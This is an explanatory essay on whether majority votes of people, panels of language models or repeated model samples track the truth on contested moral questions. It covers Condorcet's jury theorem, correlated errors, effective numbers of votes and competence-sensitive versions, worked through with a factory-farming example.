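# Does Aggregating Many Human or AI Verdicts on Contested Moral and Philosophical Questions Approach the Truth?

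## When a majority is more reliable than one voter

Aggregating verdicts means combining many judges' answers to one question into a single answer, most simply by adopting the answer that most of them gave. Juries, parliaments and expert committees do this, and AI developers do it with the outputs of language models. The best-known argument for trusting a majority over a single judge is a theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. It is the oldest of the *jury theorems*, which describe how the reliability of a group's decision depends on the group's size. Political theorists have used these theorems to defend democracy. Applying them to contested moral and philosophical questions is harder, because informed people persistently disagree and nobody has a list of correct answers to check the majority against.

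One such question is whether it is wrong to eat meat from factory farms. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 people answer that it is wrong, and six of nine different language models give the same answer. Finally, one model answers the question fifty times, with some randomness in how it generates each answer, and gives that answer 35 times. Each poll has a majority of roughly 70%. How much reason does each give to believe that eating this meat is wrong?

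The polls of models correspond to two existing practices. A *panel* is a set of different models whose answers to the same question are combined. *Self-consistency* means sampling one model several times and taking its most frequent answer. The poll of people has a less direct counterpart in training on pooled human preferences. Developers ask many people which of two answers is better, fit a *reward model* to their comparisons so it can score new answers, and use the scores to train another model. The mathematics is the same whether a voter is a person, a model or a single sample from a model. A *verdict* is one voter's answer to one question.

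### Condorcet's theorem

The theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes an *independent standard of correctness*, a fact that makes an answer right or wrong however people vote. Reliance on such facts is the central philosophical commitment of jury theorems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). Philosophers dispute whether moral questions have such facts. Condorcet thought they do. The *Editors' Introduction* to a collection of his writings, by Steven Lukes and Nadia Urbinati, describes him as a moral realist, someone who believes in objective moral truths. He expected the majority's view of what is right to become more reliable as people became more enlightened.

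Condorcet made two assumptions about the voters. They are *independent*: one voter's being right or wrong tells nothing about whether another is. They also all have the same *competence*, meaning the same probability *p* of giving the correct verdict, and *p* is greater than one half. For an odd number of voters *n* (odd so that no vote ends in a tie), the probability that the majority is correct is then

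$$P_n = \sum_{h=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{h}\, p^h (1-p)^{n-h}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *h* of the *n* voters are right, and the sum runs over every *h* that makes a majority. With three voters at *p* = 0.6, the majority is right when all three voters are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). The total probability is 0.648, a little better than one voter's 0.6.

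The theorem has two conclusions. *P*ₙ rises as voters join, and it approaches 1 as their number grows without bound. In other words, the *limit accuracy*, the value that a majority's reliability approaches in ever larger groups, is 1. The formula gives these probabilities of a correct majority:

| Competence of each voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.16 | below 0.01 |
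| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.84 | above 0.99 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

The philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann, who have long worked on jury theorems, credit the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace with the first formal proof, in 1812. They say the result was then forgotten until Duncan Black rediscovered it in the twentieth century.

The second conclusion follows from the law of large numbers. Independent votes with the same *p* behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, so the share of correct votes converges to *p* as the number of voters grows. Since *p* is above one half, a share close enough to *p* is a majority, so the probability of a correct majority goes to 1.

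How fast this happens depends on how far the share of correct votes typically strays from *p*. The standard deviation of that share is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For 101 voters at *p* = 0.55, this is about 0.05, so the majority is wrong if the share falls about one standard deviation or more below 0.55, which happens about 16% of the time. For 10,001 voters, the standard deviation is about 0.005, so a wrong majority would require a shortfall of about ten standard deviations.

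The first conclusion, that each enlargement helps, takes a different argument. Add two voters to an odd group. They can change the outcome only if the group was one vote away from the opposite result. If it was wrong by one vote, both newcomers must be right to rescue it; if it was right by one vote, both must be wrong to spoil it. Subtracting the second probability from the first, for a group of *n* = 2*m* + 1 voters, gives the change in accuracy:

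$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{2m+1}{m}\,\bigl(p(1-p)\bigr)^{m+1}(2p-1)$$

Going from one voter to three at *p* = 0.6 adds 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, which raises the probability of a correct verdict from 0.6 to 0.648. Every factor in the expression is positive except possibly the last, 2*p* − 1, which is positive when competence is above one half and negative when it is below.

### When voters lean towards error

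If competence is below one half, that last factor is negative, and every increase in the group's size makes the majority less reliable. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes approaches a number below one half as the group grows, so the probability of a correct majority goes to 0. In the table, a majority of 101 voters with competence 0.45 is correct only 16% of the time, compared with 45% for one voter alone.

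Laplace wrote in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* that when an assembly's members know little about a subject, or when the truth goes against established prejudices, each voter may be more likely to be wrong than right. The majority is then probably wrong, he argued, and the larger the assembly, the more likely the error. Meat-eating could be such a subject. If habit and appetite make the average person more likely than not to misjudge it, a majority of a million people is more likely to be wrong than a majority of a thousand.

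Voters who are each right with probability 0.3 are just as informative as voters who are each right with probability 0.7, because anyone who knew that competence was 0.3 could take the minority's answer and do very well. But one can't tell the two cases apart from the votes alone. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, used this observation to infer the possible values of competence from the vote. In a large group of independent and equally competent voters, the share of votes for an answer is very close to each voter's probability of choosing it. If 70% answer that an act is wrong, then either competence is about 0.7 and the majority is right, or it is about 0.3 and the majority is mistaken. One has to choose between these two values on other grounds.

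Goodin and Estlund suggest that people who are inclined to trust their fellow citizens will find a competence of 0.3 hard to believe, and so will side with a 70% majority. A vote of 50.1% to 49.9% gives such people much less reason to side with the majority, because a competence of 0.499 is about as believable as one of 0.501. Goodin and Estlund also describe cases where both values are hard to believe. The US Senate almost unanimously passed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorised military action in Vietnam. It is hard to believe that each senator was almost certain to be right on the matter, or almost certain to be wrong. Goodin and Estlund think it more likely that the senators had all relied on the same misleading account from President Johnson, in which case their votes were not independent.

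### More than two answers

Many contested questions have several serious answers. For example, eating factory-farmed meat might be wrong for everyone, wrong only for people who have good alternatives, or permissible. Each voter may then have well under a 50% chance of picking the correct answer, so the theorem seems not to apply.

List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved that a large group can reliably pick the correct answer from several options even if each voter is less than 50% likely to choose it. Their result covers *plurality voting*, where the answer with the most votes wins even without a majority. If voters are independent, share the same probabilities, and are more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one, the correct answer is more likely than any other to win, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as the group grows. This follows from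 the law of large numbers. If each voter chooses the correct answer with probability 0.40 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, the vote shares in a large group settle near those figures, and the correct answer comes out ahead.

The number of voters this takes depends on the gap between the correct answer and its closest rival. List and Goodin calculated that, with those three probabilities, the correct answer is the sole winner 41% of the time among 11 voters, 69% among 101 and 96.5% among 1,001. When the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the correct answer wins outright only 49% of the time even among 1,001 voters, though it is still more likely to win than either alternative.

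The competence condition is weaker here than in the two-answer theorem, but voters can still fail to meet it. They can be fairly good at avoiding most wrong answers and still be drawn to the same one. If 40% favour that answer and 35% favour the correct one, adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. On a moral question, the most tempting wrong answer may well be a moderate-sounding compromise, and the theorem does not show that voters will prefer the truth to it.

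### From the vote back to the truth

The reasoning so far shows how often the majority will be right when voters have a certain competence. Someone looking at a finished poll instead needs the probability that the winning answer is correct given the votes. The philosopher Christian List derived this probability by applying Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to Condorcet's model.

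Suppose each voter has the same competence *p* whichever answer is true, and the votes are independent once the true answer is fixed. Each vote for an answer then multiplies the odds in its favour by *p*/(1−*p*), and each vote against divides them by the same number. A vote for and a vote against cancel out. Only the lead is left, so if both answers were equally probable beforehand, a lead of *k* votes gives odds of

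$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{k}$$

to 1 that the majority is right. The six-to-three split among the nine models has a lead of three. If each model has a competence of 0.6, the odds are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. A vote of 503 to 500 also has a lead of three, and it also gives 77%. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 with one that votes 507 to 493. The second verdict is the more trustworthy under the model's assumptions, because its lead is fourteen.

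The three polls on factory-farmed meat have nearly the same percentage and very different leads:

| Poll | Lead | Odds if *p* = 0.51 | Odds if *p* = 0.55 | Odds if *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 models, 6 to 3 | 3 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 50 samples, 35 to 15 | 20 | 2.2 to 1 | 55 to 1 | 3,325 to 1 |
| 1,000 people, 700 to 300 | 400 | 8.9 million to 1 | more than 10³⁴ to 1 | more than 10⁷⁰ to 1 |

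Nobody should have that much confidence in a moral conclusion because of a survey, and fifty samples of one model shouldn't count for anywhere near a thousand times as much as nine separate models. The arithmetic is correct, so the problem must be in the assumptions. The most doubtful is that errors are independent, since people in one culture, like samples from one model, have a lot in common and may make the same mistakes, but three other assumptions also matter.

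One assumption is that both answers start out equally probable. List's general formula multiplies the prior odds, those one would give before seeing any votes, by the factor above. Overturning a strong prior therefore takes a large lead. If jurors have a competence of 0.6 and the prior probability of guilt is one in a thousand, guilt becomes 99% probable only with a lead of 29 votes. Contested moral questions have no agreed prior, so two readers of the same poll can reasonably reach different conclusions.

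The formula also requires that voters recognise either answer equally well. Suppose people call eating factory-farmed meat wrong with probability 0.7 if it is wrong, and with probability 0.4 if it is permissible. They are better than chance either way. Yet a vote of 503 to 500 for "wrong" would be strong evidence that eating it is permissible, because 50.1% is closer to the 40% expected if it is permissible than to the 70% expected if it is wrong. List shows that when competence differs in this way, the odds depend on the size of the group as well as the lead.

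Finally, the formula assumes that the voters' competence is known. If each of 1,003 voters had a competence of 0.6, about 602 should vote correctly, so a vote of 503 to 500 would be extremely unlikely. Laplace likewise argued that when a tribunal splits 501 to 500, the result suggests that each judge's chance of being right is barely above one half. A near-tie in a large group therefore deserves much less than 77% confidence. The proportion of votes does matter, because it is evidence about competence, and this is how List's result fits with Goodin and Estlund's.

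For the 1,000 people, the uncertainty about competence matters far more than anything else. Someone might be 90% sure before the poll that people's competence on this question is 0.7, give a 10% chance to its being 0.3, and have no leaning towards either answer. The vote of 700 to 300 fits "competent voters, and it is wrong" exactly as well as "incompetent voters, and it is permissible", so that person should end up 90% sure that the majority is right. A million voters with the same split would leave the figure at 90%, because counting more votes cannot remove the remaining doubt about whether people lean towards the truth on this question.

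### Two claims about large groups

The case for aggregation differs depending on which of Condorcet's two conclusions it relies on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an "increasing-reliability hypothesis", that larger groups make better decisions than smaller ones, from an "infallibility hypothesis", that huge groups are practically never wrong. It defends the first with qualifications and rejects the second as untenable. It adds that if a jury theorem implies infallibility, this may be a good reason to reject the theorem's premises.

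Either claim can fail while the other holds. If two voters with a competence of 0.6 join one with a competence of 0.9, the majority is right with probability 0.79, so the first voter would do better alone. If the two added voters had a competence of 0.8 instead, the majority would be right with probability 0.93. A bigger group can therefore do worse when competence is unequal, which matters to anyone thinking of adding weaker models to a panel. The majority's accuracy still approaches 1 as the group grows, provided the voters are independent and everyone's competence stays above one half by some fixed amount, however small. When voters share influences, adding more of them may keep improving the majority's accuracy, but that accuracy can level off below 1.

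## What shared errors do to a majority

Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters' errors are unrelated. People who have never met can still make the same mistake when something misleads all of them, so secret ballots and a ban on discussion don't guarantee unrelated errors. When voters share a source of error, extra votes improve the majority's accuracy much less than Condorcet's formula implies.

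### Common causes

Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a government that asks its economic advisers, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming. Even if the advisers don't talk to each other, they read the same published figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same theories. If one adviser wrongly predicts growth, that is evidence that the figures are misleading, so the next adviser is more likely to be wrong too. Even the weather could make their errors correlated, if it gave all the advisers a headache.

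A *common cause* of votes is anything that influences more than one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared influences on people's perspective (such as their language, concepts and methods), and shared circumstances like noise or heat, which affect people's judgment without bearing on the question. The 1,000 people in the poll on factory farming probably have all of these in common. Many have seen the same few pictures of farms, they learned what counts as cruelty in the same culture, and they all answered the same wording of the question. Language models trained on much the same text also have a lot in common.

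A common cause can also make voters more accurate. Clear evidence raises every voter's chance of being right, and misleading evidence lowers it. Either way, voters tend to get the same questions right and the same ones wrong.

If voters don't influence one another, dependence between their votes can come only from common causes. This follows from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that correlated things that don't affect each other have common causes, and that the correlation disappears once those causes are held fixed. Advisers who have the same figures, theories and weather still differ in private ways, such as how well each one slept, and how one slept is no evidence of how another did. Their votes are *conditionally independent*, meaning independent once the common influences on the voters are held fixed.

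### How many votes a correlated group is worth

The effect of shared errors on a majority can be calculated. Suppose there are *k* voters, each with competence *p*. Let *X*ᵢ be 1 if voter *i* is right and 0 if not, so that each *X*ᵢ has variance *p*(1−*p*). Let ρ, the *error correlation*, be the correlation between any two of these variables. It is 0 if the voters' errors are unrelated and 1 if all the voters are wrong on exactly the same questions. Any two of the variables then have covariance ρ*p*(1−*p*).

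Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, write the variance of the share of correct votes as the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by the square of the number of voters. There are *k* variances and *k*(*k*−1) covariances, so with equal competence and equal correlations this is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{k\,p(1-p)+k(k-1)\,\rho\,p(1-p)}{k^2}=p(1-p)\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right]$$

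Adding voters shrinks (1−ρ)/*k* towards zero but does not change ρ. The share of correct votes therefore still varies from question to question, with a variance of at least ρ*p*(1−*p*) however large the group.

With *m* independent voters, the variance would be *p*(1−*p*)/*m*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the *effective number of votes*, the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as that of the correlated ones:

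$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

As *k* grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. For groups of the same sizes as the three polls on factory-farmed meat, it comes to:

| Error correlation | 9 voters | 50 voters | 1,000 voters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 33.6 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

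Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a small survey, reduces 1,000 people to 91 effective votes. Different kinds of voters will have different correlations, so a small group can provide more effective votes than a large one. If the error correlation were 0.1 among the nine models and 0.5 among the fifty samples of one model, the models would count as five effective votes and the samples as two. Finding less similar voters can also help more than finding more of them. At a correlation of 0.3, going from nine voters to 1,000 adds less than one effective vote, while keeping nine voters and lowering the correlation to 0.1 adds more than two.

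### What the correlation leaves out

The effective number of votes measures how much the share of correct votes varies, but it doesn't give the probability that the majority is right. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, calculated that if three voters are each right 75% of the time and each pair has a correlation of 0.2, their majority could be right anywhere between 70% and 90% of the time. If their votes were independent, it would be right 84% of the time.

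The difference comes from how the errors are distributed across questions. The three voters make an average of 0.75 errors per question in both cases. In the worst case, exactly two voters are wrong on 30% of questions and exactly one is wrong on 15%. Two errors are enough to make the majority wrong, so it is wrong 30% of the time, and a single voter would do better. In the best case, all three voters are wrong on 10% of questions and exactly one is wrong on 45%. The majority is then wrong only 10% of the time, because the third shared error doesn't change the outcome and the other two voters outvote each lone error. Competence, pairwise correlation and effective number of votes are the same in both cases.

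Kaniovski also proved two theorems about voters of equal competence above one half, with the same correlation between every pair. If there are no dependencies beyond those between pairs, positive correlation makes the majority less reliable, and enlarging the group can reduce accuracy up to a certain size before it starts to help. If the votes instead follow the probability distribution closest to independence, measured by squared differences in probability, correlation has no effect on the majority's accuracy. So the correlations between pairs of voters don't by themselves determine how much a majority's accuracy will suffer.

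In a very large group, a small change in the correlation between voters' errors can determine whether the majority's accuracy approaches 1. In a model from the 1980s by Philip Boland and colleagues, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability *r* and otherwise judges independently. Suppose everyone, including the leader, has competence *p* = 0.75. If *r* is 0.3, a voter is right with probability 0.825 when the leader is right and 0.525 when the leader is wrong. Both figures exceed one half, so the majority's accuracy still approaches 1 as the group grows. If *r* is 0.4, a voter is right with probability only 0.45 when the leader is wrong. A very large group then errs whenever the leader does, so its accuracy approaches 0.75, no better than the leader's. The correlation between voters' errors is *r*², so it has risen only from 0.09 to 0.16. In a handbook chapter on jury theorems,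 Dietrich and Spiekermann give the general threshold. The majority's accuracy approaches 1 if *r* is below 1 − 1/(2*p*), which here is one third.

In a large group, the majority's accuracy therefore depends on whether a common cause, when it misleads voters, pushes their competence below one half.

### Why competence and independence are hard to have together

Holding voters' common causes fixed makes the voters independent, as Condorcet's theorem requires. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argued that this removes the justification for the theorem's other premise, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

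One argument for trusting a large panel of judges is that they are both competent and independent, so the panel will almost never be wrong. On this argument, the judges are competent because each may go wrong in strange cases, but those are rare, so each is right in well over half of all cases. They are independent because, within a single case with its particular evidence, they don't see each other's ballots, so nothing connects one judge's vote to another's.

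Both premises are reasonable, but they use different probabilities. Competence is the probability of being right in a case drawn at random from all cases, while independence is a claim about one particular case. Dietrich shows that whichever probability we use for both premises, one of the premises becomes doubtful.

If we consider one particular case and hold all its common causes fixed, it is plausible that the judges' votes are independent. But competence is then the probability of judging this case correctly on this evidence, which is below one half if the evidence is misleading. Dietrich imagines an innocent defendant who cries out "I am guilty" to protect the real murderer. Most judges will convict, and a larger panel makes the wrongful conviction more certain. An observer can't rule this out without already knowing whether the defendant is guilty. If the evidence strongly suggests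 guilt, the observer can infer that nearly all the judges will vote to convict, so their competence is close to 1 if the defendant is guilty and close to 0 if the defendant is innocent.

If we instead draw the case at random, judges are plausibly competent, since misleading cases are in the minority. Dietrich adds that people who noticed they were usually wrong could become competent by reversing their judgments. But the judges' verdicts are no longer independent. If 99 of 100 judges got a case wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, so the remaining judge probably got it wrong too.

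A compromise is to hold only some of the common causes fixed. Many versions of the theorem fix just the correct answer, such as the defendant's innocence. This doesn't make the judges independent, because an innocent defendant may have a good alibi or a damning resemblance to the murderer, and each would affect all the judges. Fixing more of the common causes makes it more plausible that the judges are independent but less plausible that they are competent.

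The poll on factory farming faces the same dilemma. If we hold fixed the arguments, habits and feelings that people now share, their answers may well be independent, but whether those influences lead people towards the truth is part of what the two sides disagree about. If we treat the question as one drawn at random, we have to decide which set of questions it was drawn from. People may be right about most moral questions, including easy ones such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun, and still be wrong about most of the contested ones. Dietrich's point about reversing one's judgments doesn't help much either, since people aren't told which moral questions they got wrong.

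### A jury theorem with a ceiling

Dietrich and Spiekermann respond to the dilemma by holding all the common causes fixed and weakening the competence assumption. In their theorem, voters can be competent on some questions and incompetent on others. A question is *easy* if its common causes make each voter more likely to be right than wrong, *misleading* if they make each voter more likely to be wrong, and *neutral* if they make each voter equally likely to be right or wrong.

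The theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the *Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem*, has two premises. One is conditional independence. The other is a *tendency to competence*: all voters have the same competence on any given question, and for every amount ε, a competence of ½ + ε is at least as probable as a competence of ½ − ε. So voters must have a competence of 0.6 at least as often as 0.4, and 0.9 at least as often as 0.1. It follows that a larger group is at least as reliable as a smaller one (again for odd numbers of voters), and that

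$$\text{limit accuracy}=\Pr(\text{easy})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(\text{neutral})$$

The limit comes from applying the law of large numbers to each question separately. A huge group is almost certainly right on an easy question, almost certainly wrong on a misleading one, and no more reliable than a coin toss on a neutral one.

The formula for adding two voters to a group of 2*m* + 1 shows why larger groups do better. The change in accuracy is a positive number times (*p*(1−*p*))^(*m*+1) × (2*p*−1), where *p* is each voter's competence. Replacing *p* with 1 − *p* reverses the sign of this expression without changing its size, so the gain on a question where competence is 0.6 equals the loss on one where it is 0.4. If the higher value in each such pair is at least as probable as the lower one, the gains at least balance the losses.

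Suppose, for example, that 80% of questions are easy, with a competence of 0.75, and 20% are misleading, with a competence of 0.25. One voter is right with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. A majority of three is right 84.4% of the time on the easy questions and 15.6% of the time on the misleading ones, which comes to 0.71 overall. No number of voters can get past 0.80:

| Mix of questions | 1 voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters | Limit |
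|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% easy, 20% misleading | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 40% easy, 60% misleading | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

These are averages over many questions. On any one question, a majority of 101 is almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong, and 0.80 is the appropriate confidence for someone who doesn't know which kind of question it is. For the same reason, the person in the previous section who was 90% sure that the public was competent stayed 90% sure of the majority's answer after a million votes.

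The errors of the voters in the first row are correlated, although no voter influences another. If everyone's competence rises and falls together at random from question to question, the correlation is the variance of that competence divided by *p*(1−*p*), where *p* is average competence. Here it is 0.04/0.2275, or about 0.18.

The second row may be closer to the situation with contested moral questions. When shared evidence and habits of thought point clearly towards the truth, people tend to come to agree, and the question stops being contested. The questions still contested could then include an unusually large share on which something misleads most people. If misleading questions are in the majority, the tendency to competence fails, and larger groups can do worse than smaller ones. In the second row, every increase in group size makes the majority less accurate, because competence is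 as far below one half on the misleading questions as it is above one half on the easy ones. But disagreement has other explanations. The considerations may be finely balanced, in which case the question is close to neutral and we learn little from a majority either way. Or one side may have an interest in resisting an answer that most people can see is right. Neither mix in the table is an estimate for actual moral questions, and we could not tell from the votes alone which mix they came from.

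A majority can also be less reliable than a single voter even when voters are right more often than wrong on average. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine that half of all questions are very easy, so that each voter has a 99% chance of being right, and half are slightly misleading, so that each has a 49% chance. One voter is then right 74% of the time. If the votes on each question are independent, the majority in a group of 1,001 is right only about 63% of the time, and this falls toward 50% as the group grows. Adding voters barely helps on the easy questions, where one voter is already nearly always right, and eventually makes the majority almost certain to be wrong on the misleading ones.

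Similar results hold when voters do influence one another. Krishna Ladha and Sven Berg studied such cases in the 1990s with models in which voters draw balls from an urn. Suppose that an urn holds three balls marked "right" and two marked "wrong". Each voter draws a ball, votes accordingly, and returns it along with a new ball of the same kind. Taken alone, each voter is right with probability 0.6, but early votes sway later ones. As voting continues, the share of correct votes settles at a level that varies from one run to the next. That level is above one half with probability 11/16, so as voters are added, the majority's accuracy rises from 0.6 to only about 0.69.

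The votes in this model are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping any two voters leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Bruno de Finetti proved that exchangeable votes behave exactly as if chance had first picked one competence for everyone and the voters had then judged independently. Imitation can therefore produce the same pattern of votes as a common cause. Ladha used de Finetti's theorem in 1993 to show, in Dietrich's summary, that a majority of exchangeable voters is more likely to be right than one voter, under some further conditions, but that except in extreme cases its accuracy does not approach 1. Exchangeability is a suitable assumption for someone reading a poll of strangers, because they have no grounds for telling one respondent from another.

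Dietrich suggests that the optimistic theorems' conclusion is more plausible if a "correct" decision means one that all the available information justifies. On this reading, acquitting a guilty defendant is correct if the evidence is too weak to convict. A huge majority might then reliably find the moral view that the arguments available today best support, even though that view could be false.

### When difficulty comes in degrees

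Actual questions don't divide neatly into easy and misleading ones. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a model in which difficulty varies continuously. They developed it for panels of language models that answer true-or-false questions. For each question, voter *j* has a hidden score

$$Z_j=\sqrt{\rho}\,U+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j$$

where *U* is a common factor that affects every voter and ξⱼ is private to voter *j*. All of these are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The voter is wrong if the score falls below a threshold τ, which one chooses so that each voter is right with probability α overall. If Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, then τ = Φ⁻¹(1−α).

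Once *U* is fixed, the voters' errors are independent, and each voter is wrong with probability Φ((τ − √ρ *U*)/√(1−ρ)). This exceeds one half exactly when *U* is below τ/√ρ, so a very large group errs on those questions and on no others. The probability of such a low *U* gives the limiting error:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

For α = 0.7 and ρ = 0.4, this is Φ(−0.524/0.632), or about 20%. One voter is wrong 30% of the time, so even an unlimited number of voters would remove only a third of the errors. The limit accuracy for other values is:

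| Accuracy of one voter | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | above 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

Turkmen and colleagues also prove that no other way of combining the votes would do better in this model, if true and false are equally likely beforehand. The votes don't contain the information needed to identify the questions that most voters get wrong.

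In this model, ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores. Turkmen and colleagues infer it for each pair of language models by finding the value that would make the two err together as often as they do. It is generally larger than the correlation between right-or-wrong outcomes, which is the ρ in the formula for effective votes. At an accuracy of 0.7, a hidden correlation of 0.4 corresponds to an outcome correlation of only about 0.25, so the ceiling is about four effective votes. Putting 0.4 into the formula would wrongly give a ceiling of 2.5.

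With these values, the model gives a much more believable result for the poll of 1,000 people. Either the majority is right and 30% of people erred, or it is wrong and 70% did. The first case requires *U* to be about −0.19, and the second requires about −1.47, which is less probable. The ratio of the bell curve's heights at these two points gives odds of about 2.9 to 1 that the majority is right, or a probability of 74%. Under independence, a competence of 0.6 gave odds of more than 10⁷⁰ to 1. A majority of 95% would give odds of about 28 to 1, so a lopsided vote is still stronger evidence than a close one.

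The model assumes that voters are right more often than not. If α were 0.45, the same calculation would give a limiting error of about 58%, compared with 55% for one voter.

### When the ceiling disappears

A large group can become almost infallible even when its members' votes are correlated. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved that a suitable voting rule approaches the correct answer as the population grows, if the average covariance between voters approaches zero and some milder conditions hold. The theorem extends an earlier result of Ladha's on majority voting and also covers plurality voting and several rules for ranking options.

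Shared errors affect a majority vote between two answers through the variance of the share of correct votes. With *k* voters, their individual variances contribute at most 1/(4*k*), which approaches zero as *k* grows. If the average covariance between voters also approaches zero, the share of correct votes settles at the voters' average competence, meaning their average probability of voting correctly. Peleg and Zamir bound the risk of a wrong majority with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far from its mean. If average competence exceeds one half, the probability of a wrong majority is at most the variance divided by the square of that excess. For example, if average competence is 0.6 and the variance is 0.0001, the probability is at most 1%.

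For the average covariance to vanish, most pairs of voters must share almost nothing that affects their votes. Suppose that 10,000 people live in groups of ten, and that members of a group always vote alike but the groups vote independently. Almost every pair of people comes from different groups, so the average correlation is below 0.001. Their votes are equivalent to 1,000 independent votes, and doubling the number of groups would double that. Pivato shows that voters who influence each other through a social network can meet the condition if the network is not too densely connected, and can still meet it after deliberating if nobody is too influential.

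As a group grows, it therefore needs more new and separate information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers doctors who each run their own test for a virus on the same patient. Each test adds new evidence, but even many tests might not settle the matter, because some feature of the patient's body might distort them all and make their errors correlated. Similarly, if people judged a moral question from their own separate experiences, as farm workers, vets or people who have lived with animals, the hundredth person could add something that the first 99 did not know. People who all respond to the same well-known arguments add more interpretations of those arguments, but much less new evidence.

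Pivato's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Peleg and Zamir construct groups in which the average covariance stays above zero but the majority is still always right. In the simplest, slightly more than half the voters are infallible and the rest all make the same mistakes. The voters who copy an opinion leader 30% of the time are another exception, because they are more likely to be right than wrong even when the leader is mistaken. Both exceptions depend on enough voters resisting the common cause when it misleads.

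That protection disappears when a single cause strongly affects nearly everyone's judgment. If a taste for meat affects how nearly everyone judges factory farming, the judgments of nearly every pair of respondents are correlated, and the average correlation is the same in a survey of a million people as in a survey of a thousand. Pivato describes a related result that Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved in 2004. When all voters rely on a small set of fallible sources, even a huge population can't be more reliable than those sources. If everyone learned about farming from the same three documentaries, a majority vote could be no more reliable than the best judgment a person could reach from those documentaries.

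## Whether contested moral questions have answers that voters tend to get right

Shared influences do no harm if they lead most people towards the truth. A majority's view on factory farming is therefore good evidence only if the question has a correct answer and people lean towards it. Both conditions are open to doubt. Estlund notes in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that some people wonder whether political questions have correct answers, and that even if they do, one can ask why ordinary voters would be good at finding them.

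### Where a correct answer could come from

Jury theorems assume a standard of correctness that is independent of the vote. If "correct" just meant "chosen by the majority", every majority would be infallible and the theorems would be pointless. Theories about the nature of morality differ on whether moral questions have such a standard.

*Moral realists* believe that moral facts don't depend on what anyone believes, wants or approves of. If eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, they think, it would still be wrong in a society where everyone approved of it. Realism supplies the standard of correctness that the theorem requires, and it is the one Condorcet had in mind. But on this view, people's moral attitudes could also be badly mistaken, which makes it harder to assume that voters are competent.

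*Constructivists* believe that moral truths are the principles people would accept under suitable conditions, such as reasoning impartially and with full information. The 1,000 people in the poll can also be wrong by this standard, because they are neither impartial nor fully informed and may misjudge what they would accept if they were. But there may be no single correct answer if people would still disagree under those conditions, as they might on questions that have divided thoughtful people for centuries. And if a constructivist treats an actual vote as the suitable procedure, the majority again cannot be wrong.

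In *An epistemic theory of democracy*, Goodin and Spiekermann (2018) argue that jury theorems don't require moral realism, and offer two alternatives. Under *moral conventionalism*, a community's moral norms are whatever its members broadly accept on reflection. Under *moral majoritarianism*, people have different values, so different answers are correct from their points of view, and the community should adopt the answer that is correct from the larger group's point of view.

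On either view, the majority can still be wrong. A community that condemns needless cruelty may not have noticed that this norm rules out some of its farms, and someone who cares about animal suffering may vote for a farming reform that makes it worse. So the standard exists before the vote, though it differs from the realist's. If 700 of 1,000 randomly chosen people call eating this meat wrong, that is excellent evidence of what the public thinks, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. We don't need a jury theorem to show this, and people who argue about meat aren't usually arguing about public opinion. Conventionalism also requires broad agreement on norms, and where people disagree deeply, there may be no shared norm to settle a contested question.

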